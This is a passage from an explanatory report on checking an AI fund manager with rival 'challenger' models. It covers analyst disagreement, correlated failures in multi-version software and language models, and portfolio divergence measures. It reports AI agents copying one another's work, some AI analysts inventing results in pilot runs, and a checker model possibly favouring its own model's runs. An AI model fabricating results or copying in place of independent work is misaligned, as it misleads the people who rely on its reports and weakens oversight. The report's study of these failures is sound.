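Clients' share of trading volume was one of the simplest questions, because the data flag every client trade. The middle half of the teams put the change between −3.5% and −2.4% a year. On market efficiency, which teams had to define for themselves, the middle half ranged from −6.2% to +0.5%, so they disagreed even on the direction. Some results were absurd. One team estimated that clients' trading costs fell by more than 6 million percent a year, probably because it averaged percentage changes in a number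 that is sometimes close to zero.

Menkveld and his co-authors found that the spread across teams was about as large as the standard error a typical team reported for its own estimate, and that participants underestimated the spread. An AI fund manager that reports a margin of error around its forecast may have the same problem, since that margin would normally be calculated as if the manager's own method were correct.

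These teams were measuring the past, whereas a fund has to forecast, which adds another source of disagreement. But the fund could reduce disagreement by defining its questions more tightly than the organisers did. We can't tell from the experiment which matters more.

### 150 AI agents repeat the experiment

Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao, of the University of Texas at Dallas, ran a similar experiment to test whether AI systems trained on much the same textbooks also disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes how they used 150 AI agents, programs that write and run their own code. Of these, 100 used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 used its Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares, then estimated how six features of the market had changed and wrote a report. Gao and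 Xiao isolated the agents from one another because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied the others' work.

The table shows the results in percent a year. The spread is the interquartile range, the gap between the estimates a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. "Later spread" is the spread after the agents saw the five top-rated reports and revised their work.

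| What changed? | Median | First spread | Later spread | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 5.68 | Absolute or signed measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Straight-line or logarithmic trend | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 3.01 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
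| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Straight-line or logarithmic trend | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | 2.09 | Which measure of impact | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case of a disagreement without an error. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both are correct because people traded fewer shares, but each share cost more. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so an auditor who read only one report would have had no hint that the other measure showed the opposite trend.

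The quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, produced almost no disagreement. Gao and Xiao's instructions defined it exactly but didn't say how to measure "daily trading volume", so much of the difference between the two results comes from the wording of the question. A fund that asks its champion and challengers for "a prudent allocation" should expect more alarms than one that specifies the horizon, currency and risk limit.

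The 95% figure is for trading volume alone. A single choice explained most of the variance on three of the six questions, and on volatility the agents also agreed closely once they used the same type of trend. For market efficiency and the realised spread, which is roughly what a dealer keeps from a trade after prices have moved, several choices mattered together.

Some of these choices look trivial. One measure of market efficiency is the correlation between one price change and the next, which should be about zero in an efficient market. An analyst can track either the correlation itself or its distance from zero, a choice few auditors would think to ask about. Among the agents that used this measure, tracking the correlation itself gave a median change of −0.6% a year, while tracking its distance from zero gave +1.6%.

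### Each model has its habits

The two Anthropic models tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used the correlation just described, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over short and long periods. Gao and Xiao also gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's models. All but one measured volume in shares. The exception measured it in dollars and got +5.8%, close to the result of the Anthropic agents that used dollars. For volume, the choice of measure affected the result far more than which company had built the model.

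Gao and Xiao's figures only partly support their conclusion that much of the variation comes from differences between models. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), their earlier account of the same experiment, the choice between Sonnet and Opus explains 45% of the variance for the quoted spread, but only 2% to 13% on four other questions. The Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions.

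A fund should run the champion several times on the same inputs before interpreting a gap between the champion and a challenger. If the champion's own answers range from 62% to 74% in shares, a challenger's answer of 60% is not very surprising. It would be more worrying that the fund is about to move billions of dollars based on just one answer from that range.

Huang and colleagues compared AI agents with the 164 human teams by running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times on the original six hypotheses. Because the data were confidential, the model received only a description of them and wrote code for the researchers to run. The AI runs produced far fewer extreme results than the human teams, but their interquartile range was narrower on only three hypotheses and wider on two.

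The AI runs also used fewer distinct methods of analysis. A fair number of human teams removed outliers or the first and last minutes of trading, but the AI runs rarely did. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, every agent fitted a trend line by regression, whereas 58% of the human teams averaged relative changes. A rival team that uses a similar AI model may therefore never raise some objections that a human analyst would. Huang and colleagues call such departures from human practice "AI errors", but they take no position on who was right.

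### Review did not settle the differences, and imitation hid some of them

After the first round, two AI reviewers criticised each of the 150 agents' reports, and the agents revised their work. Gao and Xiao found that 42% of the agents changed a measure, yet the spread of their estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. Each agent had received different criticism and revised its work differently.

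Human teams had responded better to feedback. The spread of their estimates fell by 47% over four stages, although the questions were mostly different. In the last stage, teams could also adjust their estimates without new analysis. Gao and Xiao gave their reviewers simple instructions and tested only one round, so a better design might have a larger effect.

The agents then read the five reports with the highest ratings. Gao and Xiao report that the spread fell by 80% to 99% within groups of agents that used the same measure. Across all the agents, however, the spread fell on three questions, stayed the same on one and rose on two.

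Four of the five top reports used the same measure of price impact (how far trades move the price), and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. The top reports were split on whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares. Of the agents that had used dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Careful reconsideration does not easily explain switching in both directions. Gao and Xiao attribute it to imitation and note that AI reviewers had chosen the top reports, perhaps according to their own preferences.

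A fund that shows its challengers the champion's portfolio before they answer might mistake copying for confirmation. Even after an alarm, a challenger might read the champion's reasoning and change its answer without having found a mistake in its own reasoning. The office should keep the original answers and ask for a specific reason for any change.

### The same pattern outside finance

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested whether AI analysts agree when they are told exactly what to estimate. The study used nearly 5,000 runs of four models released in 2025. The runs covered three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. For each question, the researchers specified the quantity to estimate,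 down to the type of comparison.

The answers still differed widely. On television news, even the runs that passed a validity check disagreed about the direction of the effect. The differences came from choices such as how many other variables to control for and whether to pool surveys from different years. Tighter questions would mean fewer alarms at a fund, but this result suggests that many would remain.

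Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to look for evidence in its favour. The most extreme instruction was to try many analyses until one worked. The share of valid runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under that instruction than under the most sceptical one, depending on the subject. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. So a rival team that wanted to discredit the champion could probably instruct its challenger to find evidence against it, and the result might pass a technical review.

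### How often is it a plain error?

Plain errors are common in this kind of work. A third of the runs in Bertran and colleagues' study failed the validity check, and in pilot runs some analysts had invented their results. Even with neutral instructions, 23% failed. The checker was also an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it rejected its own model's runs least often, which may be because those runs were better or because it was lenient. Humans make mistakes too. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a study in which other researchers reran the code of 168 research teams and got exactly the same results only 52% of the time.

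But removing the bad work does not remove the disagreement. The valid runs in Bertran and colleagues' study still contradicted one another. Among the human finance teams, the spread was only about a third smaller for more highly rated work. If the champion and its challengers have all passed thorough testing, most of their large disagreements will probably come from choices that a competent person could defend.

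Gao and Xiao's second experiment is the closest thing in this research to a champion and a challenger. They built a procedure in which AI agents list the defensible choices behind a published study, rerun the study under many combinations of those choices, and check one another's code. Anthropic's models applied it to ten papers from a management journal. The checks found five errors serious enough to halt the work and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the results would have looked plausible. The agents fixed the error or answered the objection in every case before anyone used the results.

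Gao and Xiao then had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole exercise without access to the first set of answers. The two systems reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On three of the other four, they differed over which statistical test should decide the verdict. On the last, the OpenAI model never included an adjustment that the Anthropic models had applied throughout, so it found that 46% of reasonable analyses supported the paper's conclusion, against 10% in the first assessment.

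Ten papers is a small sample, but in all four cases the disagreement led to a specific choice that a reviewer could examine. More capable models may still disagree in this way. When Gao and Xiao added a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and compared all three on four papers, the models agreed where textbooks give a settled answer and disagreed where several tests were defensible. For most questions about the next decade's returns, several tests are defensible.

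When two competent models disagree, a review office should begin by asking which choice separates them and who can justify it, while checking for plain errors. The champion's own explanation might not reveal that choice. Gao and Xiao studied 324 finance papers and found that a single choice could decide the result in 16% of those that claimed an effect in a particular direction. AI agents also identified the choices most likely to overturn each paper's claim, and in 42% of cases the human authors had not mentioned them.

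## How much does agreement prove when rival teams share blind spots?

When a challenger agrees with the champion, the trade goes ahead. How much safer that trade is than an unchecked one depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors. In experiments with software and with language models, ρ is often well above zero, even when the people who built the models had no contact with each other.

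### What correlation does to the check

Take the earlier example again, in which the champion and a challenger each get 5% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. When two models have the same error rate e, the formula for the catch rate simplifies to

Catch rate = (1 − e) × (1 − ρ)

| ρ | Errors both models make per year | Catch rate | Alarms per year | Chance the champion is wrong when the two agree |
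|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95% | 95 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 76% | 76 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 21.5 | 57% | 57 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 38% | 38 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 40.5 | 19% | 19 | 4.1% |

The last column is the rate of shared errors divided by the rate of agreement. At ρ = 0.6, both models are wrong on 3.1% of decisions and they agree on 96.2%, which gives 3.2%.

If the teams' errors are unrelated, agreement cuts the chance of an error from 5% to 0.3%. If they are correlated at ρ = 0.6, agreement cuts it only to 3.2%. The challenger then catches 38% of the champion's errors instead of 95%, so the fund misses 31 of 50 a year. As explained earlier, the review office could not detect this drop from the alarms alone.

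### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To protect critical systems against bugs, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Airbus used a two-program variant, similar to a champion and a challenger, in the slat and flap controls of the A310. If the two outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay.

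The case for these designs rested on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simple missile-defence program from the same description. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

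Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million test cases. Individually, the students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The gap is about 100.5 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

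Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. Chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure. The correlation between the two programs' failures was about 0.59, so the 0.6 in the table is plausible, although most pairs shared few failures or none.

In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault they had traced involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers hadn't prevented them. Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from a badly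 written description. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software shared several faults with the others.

### The critics and the reply

The results annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop it, and several of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. Avizienis and his colleagues complained that students had written short programs as a class project, without a disciplined development process, and that 200 tests were far too few. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

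Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the critics had published for their own programs. The programs had to pass the 200 tests in addition to any testing the students had done. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Its 64-page task description dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

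Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that the system gives a wrong answer only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which can't produce an answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence, but the objection deserves more weight for a fund, which can usually hold a trade for a day while someone investigates. If both models are wrong in different ways, comparing their outputs still reveals a problem. The figure of 1,255 therefore overstates how often a comparison between programs would have missed a joint failure, though Knight and Leveson's data on joint failures don't show by how much.

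Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives the critics some support. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process and more testing, only two similar faults occurred during development, and neither affected more than two programs. A typical group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program, compared with only a fourfold improvement in the NASA experiment. Bishop attributes most of the difference to better programs with fewer faults in common, so the discipline the critics wanted seems to help.

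He also suspects that the missile task was close to a worst case, because of an effect called error masking. Many of the program's outputs depended on whether at least one of several conditions was true. If one condition was clearly true, a mistake in another did not change the output. Mistakes showed up only when all the other conditions were false. This happened on the same inputs for every program, so two unrelated bugs could show up together.

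Suppose a fund's rules cap shares at 70% and all three models would each allocate more without the cap. Every model then proposes 70%, however different their forecasts, and any errors in those forecasts stay hidden until the cap stops binding. That is another reason to record the forecasts as well as the final weights.

### Hard cases are enough to create correlation

Two teams can make the same errors without sharing teachers, textbooks or code. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that this can happen just because some cases are harder than others.

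Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team gets a particular decision wrong. It is low for easy decisions and high for hard ones, and its average over all decisions is p. If two teams work with no contact at all, both get a given decision wrong with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all decisions, this is

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across decisions. It is zero if every decision is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the two teams fail together more often than p², the rate for unrelated errors. The correlation between the teams' errors is ρ = Var(θ) / (p × (1 − p)).

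Suppose 900 of the fund's 1,000 decisions are routine, with a 1% chance of error, and 100 are hard, with a 41% chance. Each model makes 9 errors on the routine decisions and 41 on the hard ones, still 5% overall. But both are wrong on about 17 decisions, up from 2.5, and the catch rate falls from 95% to 66%. Nearly all the missed errors are among the hard decisions, where the fund most needs the help. Hard decisions would probably include those made in a financial crisis, when little in the historical data resembles the present.

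Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller refined the theory in 1989. They pointed out that teams using different methods may find different decisions hard. If θA and θB are the chances of error under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same decisions are hard for both methods, but it can be negative if different decisions are hard for each. In the example, suppose a different set of 100 decisions is hard for the challenger's method. Both models are then wrong on the same decision only about once a year, and the catch rate is 98%, higher than if their errors were unrelated.

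Negative correlation does occur in practice. Bishop describes an experiment with nuclear reactor protection software in which a fault in one program always produced a 1 and the matching fault in another always produced a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. A fund might get the same benefit from a challenger that tends to be too cautious where the champion tends to be too bold, but it would also get more false alarms.

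This theory also suggests that a fund could ask its rival teams which parts of the task gave them the most trouble, then have people examine the decisions involving those parts even when all the models agree. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers the same question and got surprisingly similar answers.

### AI agents write the programs again

AI coding agents can now write dozens of versions of a program faster and more cheaply than students can. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with these agents. They gave the original description to five coding tools running 23 language models between them, and asked for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

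Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, but the other programs' failures were again correlated. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected by chance, a gap of 29 standard deviations.

Most of this came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the programs sometimes gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code from several companies' models. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

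Ron and colleagues are still optimistic because voting reduced failures. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. Just over two-thirds of the groups never failed.

Those averages need careful reading because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the single-program failures. Two good programs in a group easily outvote it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs each on average. Almost all of those failures must come from the shared circle mistake, since two programs that make it outvote a correct one. Rival models would therefore protect a fund well against a champion with unusual faults, but much less well against one whose faults the rivals share.

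The missile task is a single problem from the 1980s, so a wider test is useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On an average problem, 66% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would by chance. On unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, the figure rose to 72%, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard cases.

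Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been unrelated. The actual gain was 43% of that amount with groups of three and 44% with groups of five, so adding challengers does little to correct shared errors.

Even failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake of judging a grid by its overall size and ignoring how its contents were arranged. This is partly good for a fund, because two models built on the same misconception may still produce different portfolios, and the difference would raise an alarm. But the review office might then find only the difference between the portfolios and miss the misconception behind both.

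### Do better language models share more errors?

A champion that reads company accounts and news would probably be built on a large language model, and so might its challengers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such models choose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from Stanford's HELM project with 71 models and one from the company Hugging Face with 349.

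| Collection | Same wrong answer when both models err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Unlike ρ, these percentages apply only when both models are wrong. They matter because most investment questions have more than two possible answers, so two wrong models can disagree. If ρ is still 0.6 but two wrong models give the same answer only 60% of the time, both models are wrong on 3.1% of decisions but agree on the wrong answer on only 1.9%. The catch rate is then 63%, compared with 38% for yes-or-no questions.

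The most worrying finding for a fund is that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models sharing a company or design. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A fund that bought its champion from one company and its challenger from the other would have believed it had an independent check.

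Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure of their own, called CAPA. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they agree on 90% instead, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more than they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 means they agree completely. Where possible, the measure uses the probability each model gives every option,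 so two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly the same.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Both studies have limitations that call for caution. Goel and colleagues took their data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used for one of their collections, so the two results are not fully independent. Kim's estimate of chance agreement treats all wrong answers as equally tempting, although some are designed to be plausible. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same error.

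In later work on the programming contests, Nogueira's team found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of the earlier trend. They suggest that stronger models avoid the simple mistakes that weaker ones share. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because their twelve models did not include the largest available and code is different from multiple-choice questions. But a fund can't assume that the earlier trend applies to its own models and tasks.

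In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, some of them from 2026, on ten sets of questions. To account for tempting wrong answers, they used the other 36 models to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong models would agree anyway. Pairs of models still shared errors more often than estimated. The researchers adjusted for capability instead of studying its effect, so their results don't settle whether better models share more errors.

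Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models would share errors. A file-compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so if two models' answers to open-ended questions compress much better together than apart, the models probably write in similar ways. The researchers corrected this measure for the mix of characters in each text and compared it with the errors the models shared on other questions. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. The correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten sets of questions.

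The more similar two models were, the more errors they tended to share, though the relationship was weak but consistent. The score for shared errors fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. A fund could use a similarity test to rule out a challenger that is obviously too close to the champion. It should not treat a low similarity score as proof of independence, since even the most different pairs shared some errors.

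### Two failures in finance

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with computer models lost heavily within days. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week. These firms competed and guarded their models closely, so they were about as separate as rival teams can be.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, of MIT, could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which bought shares that had just fallen and sold shares that had just risen. It lost about 7% in three days, then regained most of that on the fourth. Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Those sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, some of which then had to sell too. This explanation fits the pattern of losses, but they could not prove it without trading records.

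The firms had probably studied the same research, bought the same databases and looked for the same kinds of bargain. Copying is an unlikely cause of the overlap, given their secrecy. If one firm had asked another to check its portfolio, the second firm's model might well have approved it. Neither model would have counted how many other investors held the same shares, and this crowding turned out to be the main danger. A public fund that recruits its rival teams from this industry could have the same problem. If three models pick the same shares, the review office should ask who else owns them.

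The other case involves a rating agency, which is supposed to form its own view of a product's risk. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO arranged a product called a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) for sale in Australia. It used leverage to bet that large companies would repay their debts, and increased the bet after losses to win the money back. Standard & Poor's gave it the top rating, AAA. Local councils in New South Wales bought it through an adviser, Local Government Financial Services, and lost about 90% of their money in the financial crisis.

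The councils, with Bathurst's named first, sued and won in the Federal Court of Australia in 2012. Judge Jayne Jagot found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the product that rating. Among other failings, Standard & Poor's had accepted ABN AMRO's figure of 15% for the volatility of the relevant credit markets without calculating it from the data. The true historical figure was nearly twice as high. An appeal court upheld the main findings in 2014.

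Standard & Poor's was a separate company with its own staff and model, but once its most important input came from the seller, it could do little more than confirm the seller's arithmetic. A challenger that took its estimate of market risk from the champion's team would have the same defect, even if the organisation chart showed two separate teams.

Moody's, the rival agency, also gave top ratings to some CPDOs. In early 2007 one of its analysts discovered that a coding error had raised the results for certain European CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 notches on the rating scale, according to a 2010 SEC report. An investor who saw AAA from both agencies would have been reassured by the agreement, even though Moody's had made this error and the other agency had used a number from the seller.

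### What the teams should vary

A fund can make its rival teams differ in several ways, but researchers have tested only some of them. In the table, "share of the possible gain" means the benefit of voting among three programs, as a fraction of what the benefit would have been if their failures were unrelated.

| What varies | Result when it varies | Result when it stays the same | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
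| Language model | 44% of the possible gain | 27% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Programming language | 44% of the possible gain | 37% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Style of instruction | 44% of the possible gain | 41% | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Coding tool | 55% of failing pairs fail on identical inputs | 65% | Ron and colleagues |
| Company | Same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points less often | – | Kim and colleagues |

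The best-supported choice is to give each team a different language model. Two teams that adapt the same model with different instructions would appear separate but gain very little independence. Buying the models from different companies helps a bit, but the fund should still test for overlap directly, because the companies may have trained their models on much of the same text.

The case for different methods rests mainly on Littlewood and Miller's theory. No experiment in this report tested it on investment decisions. AI analysts given the same financial data have tended to use a narrower range of methods than people do, so the fund would have to assign methods to the teams. One team could forecast returns from company accounts, while another used only interest rates and economic statistics. Each would probably miss some things that the other would catch.

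Different data is harder to arrange. All the models need data frozen at the same moment, but if they also share a supplier, a wrong price from that supplier will cause errors in all of them without triggering an alarm. The fund could keep the shared cutoff time and let at least one team buy its data elsewhere, though this would cause some extra alarms over trivial differences between suppliers. The evidence for separate data comes from cases such as the CPDO rather than controlled experiments, but the reasoning is simple enough that a fund shouldn't wait for an experiment.

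The fund's instructions to the teams could also cause shared errors. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote the same reactor protection program. Every fault found by comparing the programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the written requirements, and two of those faults appeared in two of the three programs. A fund should therefore state its goals and limits precisely but let the teams decide how to meet them, since detailed instructions on method would make the models alike, as at UCLA. Knight and Leveson answered their programmers' questions by email and sent everyone a correction if a question revealed a flaw in the requirements. This would also suit a fund, because an informal chat could pass one team's interpretation to another.

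The imitation among AI analysts described earlier directly supports hiding the champion's outputs from the teams until they have answered. Those outputs should include its forecasts, risk estimates and explanations as well as its proposed trades.

The fund's current holdings are an exception. A challenger needs them to work out which trades to propose, but they also reflect the champion's past decisions. A sensible compromise is to give each challenger the holdings only after it has submitted its forecasts and ideal portfolio. It can then calculate the trades and their costs.

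The champion's past decisions could also reach a challenger through its training data. If the fund publishes the champion's reasoning for citizens, a language model trained a year later may well have been trained on it. The fund could delay publication, or keep at least one challenger on a model trained before the champion started work. That model would gradually fall behind newer ones, so the fund would have to decide how much performance to give up for its independence.

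## When should a divergence trigger a review, and how can it be settled?

After the champion and its challengers submit their portfolios, someone has to decide which differences to review, because the example fund makes about four material decisions a day and can't investigate them all. Comparing the portfolio weights alone would be a poor way to choose, because it can make a trivial disagreement look large or hide a serious one.

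### Two ways to measure the gap

Active share is the proportion of one portfolio that differs from another. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two portfolios' asset weights, as Morningstar's *How to measure a fund's level of active management* explains. Without the halving, each dollar moved from one asset to another would count twice. *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (Cremers and Petajisto, 2007) introduced active share to compare funds with their benchmarks, and used it alongside tracking error, an older measure.

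Tracking error is the expected volatility of the difference between two portfolios' returns:

√(d′Σd)

Here d is the list of differences in weight, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how widely each asset's return swings and how closely each pair of assets moves together. Suppose the champion holds 10 percentage points more of asset A than a challenger does, and 10 points less of asset B. The volatility of A is 16% and that of B is 20%. If r is the correlation between their returns, the formula becomes

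0.10 × √(0.16² + 0.20² − 2 × r × 0.16 × 0.20)

Active share is 10% whatever the correlation between the two assets, but tracking error is 2.6% if the correlation is 0 and 1.2% if it is 0.8. When two assets rise and fall together, holding one instead of the other makes little difference to the fund's return.

Tracking error can also be used to estimate the loss from choosing the wrong model. If two models use the same risk estimates and no limit restricts their portfolios, the risk-adjusted loss per year from holding the wrong portfolio is (k/2) × (tracking error)², where k is the fund's risk aversion. Challenger B's portfolio, with 60% in shares, has a tracking error of 2% against the champion's, which has 70%. With k at 1.5, the loss is $300 million a year, the same as before. Because the loss grows with the square of the tracking error, a gap half as large produces a quarter of the loss.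 Most small gaps aren't worth a review unless they keep recurring in the same direction.

However, tracking error depends on whose risk estimates are used. In the example, if the champion's model estimated the correlation at 0.8 and the challenger's estimated it at 0, the same gap would measure 1.2% using the champion's estimate and 2.6% using the challenger's. The office should calculate the figure with each model's estimates and act on the largest. Otherwise, if the champion underestimated risk, its disagreements with the challengers would also look less serious than they are.

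Active share is a useful second measure because it can be calculated without a risk model. Suppose two assets each have a volatility of 20% and their correlation is 0.99. Moving $100 billion of the $1 trillion fund from one to the other produces a tracking error of less than 0.3%, which would probably raise no alarm. But the correlation is only an estimate, and $100 billion is a large amount to risk on it. An alarm based on active share would flag the trade. A very low active share could also help the fund spot a challenger that copies the champion. Morningstar notes that regulators use the measure to look for supposedly active funds that closely follow their benchmark.

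Neither measure shows which portfolio is better. University of Notre Dame's *Active Share* makes this point about funds and benchmarks, and the same is true of two models.

### Why small differences in forecasts produce large trades

Challenger B's portfolio showed how an optimiser can magnify a small disagreement. The effect is much stronger when two assets are close substitutes. Suppose the fund can invest in two share markets with volatilities of 20% each and a correlation of 0.95. The challenger expects each to earn 4.1% more than bonds. The champion expects 4.2% from the first and 4.0% from the second.

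| | Challenger | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in first market | 35% | 68% |
| Weight in second market | 35% | 2% |
| Expected extra return of the portfolio | 2.87% | 2.94% |
| Volatility of the portfolio | 13.8% | 14.0% |

A change of 0.1 percentage points in each forecast moves a third of the fund, about $333 billion. The optimiser's formula explains why. With two equally volatile assets, the difference between their weights is

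(m1 − m2) / (k × s² × (1 − r))

where m1 and m2 are the forecasts. When r is close to 1, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, so even a small difference in forecasts produces a large difference in weights. Switching between near-identical assets adds almost no risk, and the optimiser therefore switches a great deal to gain a small expected return.

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found the same effect in portfolios in which bets on falling prices were not allowed. A surprisingly small increase in the forecast for one asset removed half the others from the portfolio but barely changed its expected return and volatility. Chopra and Ziemba (1993) estimated that, for a typical investor, errors in forecast returns are about ten times as damaging as similar errors in the volatilities. *The Mathematics of Heuristic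 Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) gives a general formula for this sensitivity and argues that a rule based on volatility alone can do better in practice because it leaves out the least reliable input.

Investors disagree about how much this instability matters. Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that people exaggerate it. If two assets are alike, a mistake in dividing money between them costs little, and if they are very different, small errors don't change the weights much. Michaud (2019), in a *Comment on* Kritzman's article, tested Kritzman's examples by simulating what an investor would earn after estimating the inputs from 60 months of returns. In the example with eight similar countries, the optimised portfolios did worse on average than putting an equal amount in each. Michaud runs a firm that offers an alternative method of optimisation, so he has an interest in the answer. Both men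 could be right about the example fund. A single $333 billion gap between two similar markets may cost little, while an optimiser that keeps responding to noise in its forecasts could do worse than a much simpler rule.

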